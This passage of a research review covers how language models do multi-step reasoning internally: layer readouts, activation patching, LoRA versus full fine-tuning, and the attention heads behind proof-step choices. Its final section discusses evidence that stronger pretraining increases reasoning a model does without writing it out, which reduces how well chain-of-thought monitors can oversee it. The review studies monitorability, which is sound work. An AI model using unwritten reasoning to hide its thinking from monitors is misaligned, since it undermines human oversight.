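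The researchers generated 100 stories for each number of hops. They applied the model's output weights to the vector at the last position after each layer to see when the answer became readable. In all the models, family words in general became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. This is some evidence that larger models use more layers for longer chains, but accuracy on the long chains was often poor. Phi-4-Reasoning, for instance, got up to 50% of ten-hop answers right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer. Curth and colleagues suggest that the prompt format may partly explain this drop.

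They also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to trace how the change reached the answer. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word in earlier layers. It also began to reach the last position earlier on average, but not in stories with a wider range of relations. The main patching experiment used stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters. After the change, a single word, such as "father", determined that the answer was "uncle" or "aunt", so a model could answer correctly by finding that word instead of combining the whole chain.

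Fine-tuning made it clearer how the models used their layers. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by training a small number of weights added to the attention layers (LoRA).

| Training | Layer at which the answer becomes readable | Stories with 11 to 15 hops |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | later for longer chains, especially in larger models | accuracy falls |
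| LoRA | similar for all lengths | accuracy holds up |

The models that most clearly used more layers for longer chains were therefore the ones that failed beyond the trained length. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had already used all their layers for the training problems, leaving none for longer ones. The LoRA models' success is also less conclusive than it looks, because the longest stories contain more sibling relations and may allow shortcuts.

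Neither result shows how a model combines the family relations. It could work from one end of the chain to the other, or combine separate pairs and join the results later. It can also start combining relations while it reads the story, before it reaches the last position. Patching showed that the fine-tuned models did this, passing information about earlier relations into the vectors of later family words. Measuring only the layer at which the answer appears at the last position therefore misses the computation done at earlier positions.

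Two studies from 2025, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, found no evidence that models use more layers for harder problems. Curth and colleagues think their results differ from Hu's because Hu's group controlled difficulty less tightly and averaged over many answer tokens. That explanation is plausible, but Curth's group also has limited evidence for pretrained models.

### Circuits for written proofs

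A model that writes out a proof still has to choose each step internally. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies these choices in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Each line of the proof names one or more known facts, the rule that applies to them and the new fact. The synthetic problems contain 8 to 18 facts and rules and use letters as statements.

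The researchers first looked for tokens that the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these tokens involved one of three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another fact to the same step, or which rule to apply. In the running example, a model that has established A and F can apply either A→B or F→G. Once it has established C and G, it can use C alone for C→D or both facts for C∧G→J.

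Nguyen and colleagues then changed individual facts, rules or worked examples and used activation patching to find the heads responsible for each decision. Heads that read the facts and rules tended to be in earlier layers than heads that made the decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the output of a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

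Removing about 3% of all heads, chosen for their role in the three decisions, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to almost zero in every model. Removing the same number at random did much less damage. The models still wrote proofs in the right format, but the content was wrong. Removing all of the chosen heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than random removal did, so these heads are not used only for deduction.

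The demonstrations in the prompt influence which fact the model selects next. Some demonstrations used breadth-first search and others used depth-first search, and Nguyen and colleagues found attention heads that respond to this difference. The order of a written proof can therefore reflect the examples in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about how the same model would search without writing out the proof.

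In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, probes found few computed results in Qwen2.5-7B and other models before the models wrote any steps. Nguyen and colleagues' circuits are consistent with a similar process, in which the text stores the established facts and each forward pass selects the next inference. Their results do not show how far ahead the model searches to select it.

### Unwritten reasoning in frontier models

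The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The public evidence on frontier models is mainly about their ability to perform well without writing out their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also helped.

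In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The correlation could arise because models that predict text better have learned to merge paths, chain more reliably or recognise more statistical patterns, or because they have memorised more intermediate results.

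Extra sequential computation may also contribute. An article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) recounts a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers, as looped transformers do. According to the article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If each inference takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth can at most roughly double the length of a chain that a model follows one step at a time. A larger gain would need another explanation, but better use of the existing layers is as plausible as path merging.

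In the same article, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that stronger models write shorter reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. A shorter written proof is therefore not evidence that the model did the missing steps internally. Even a high score with no written steps doesn't show which method the model used, since models can also answer correctly by using the kind of shortcuts that fail when the premises are shuffled.
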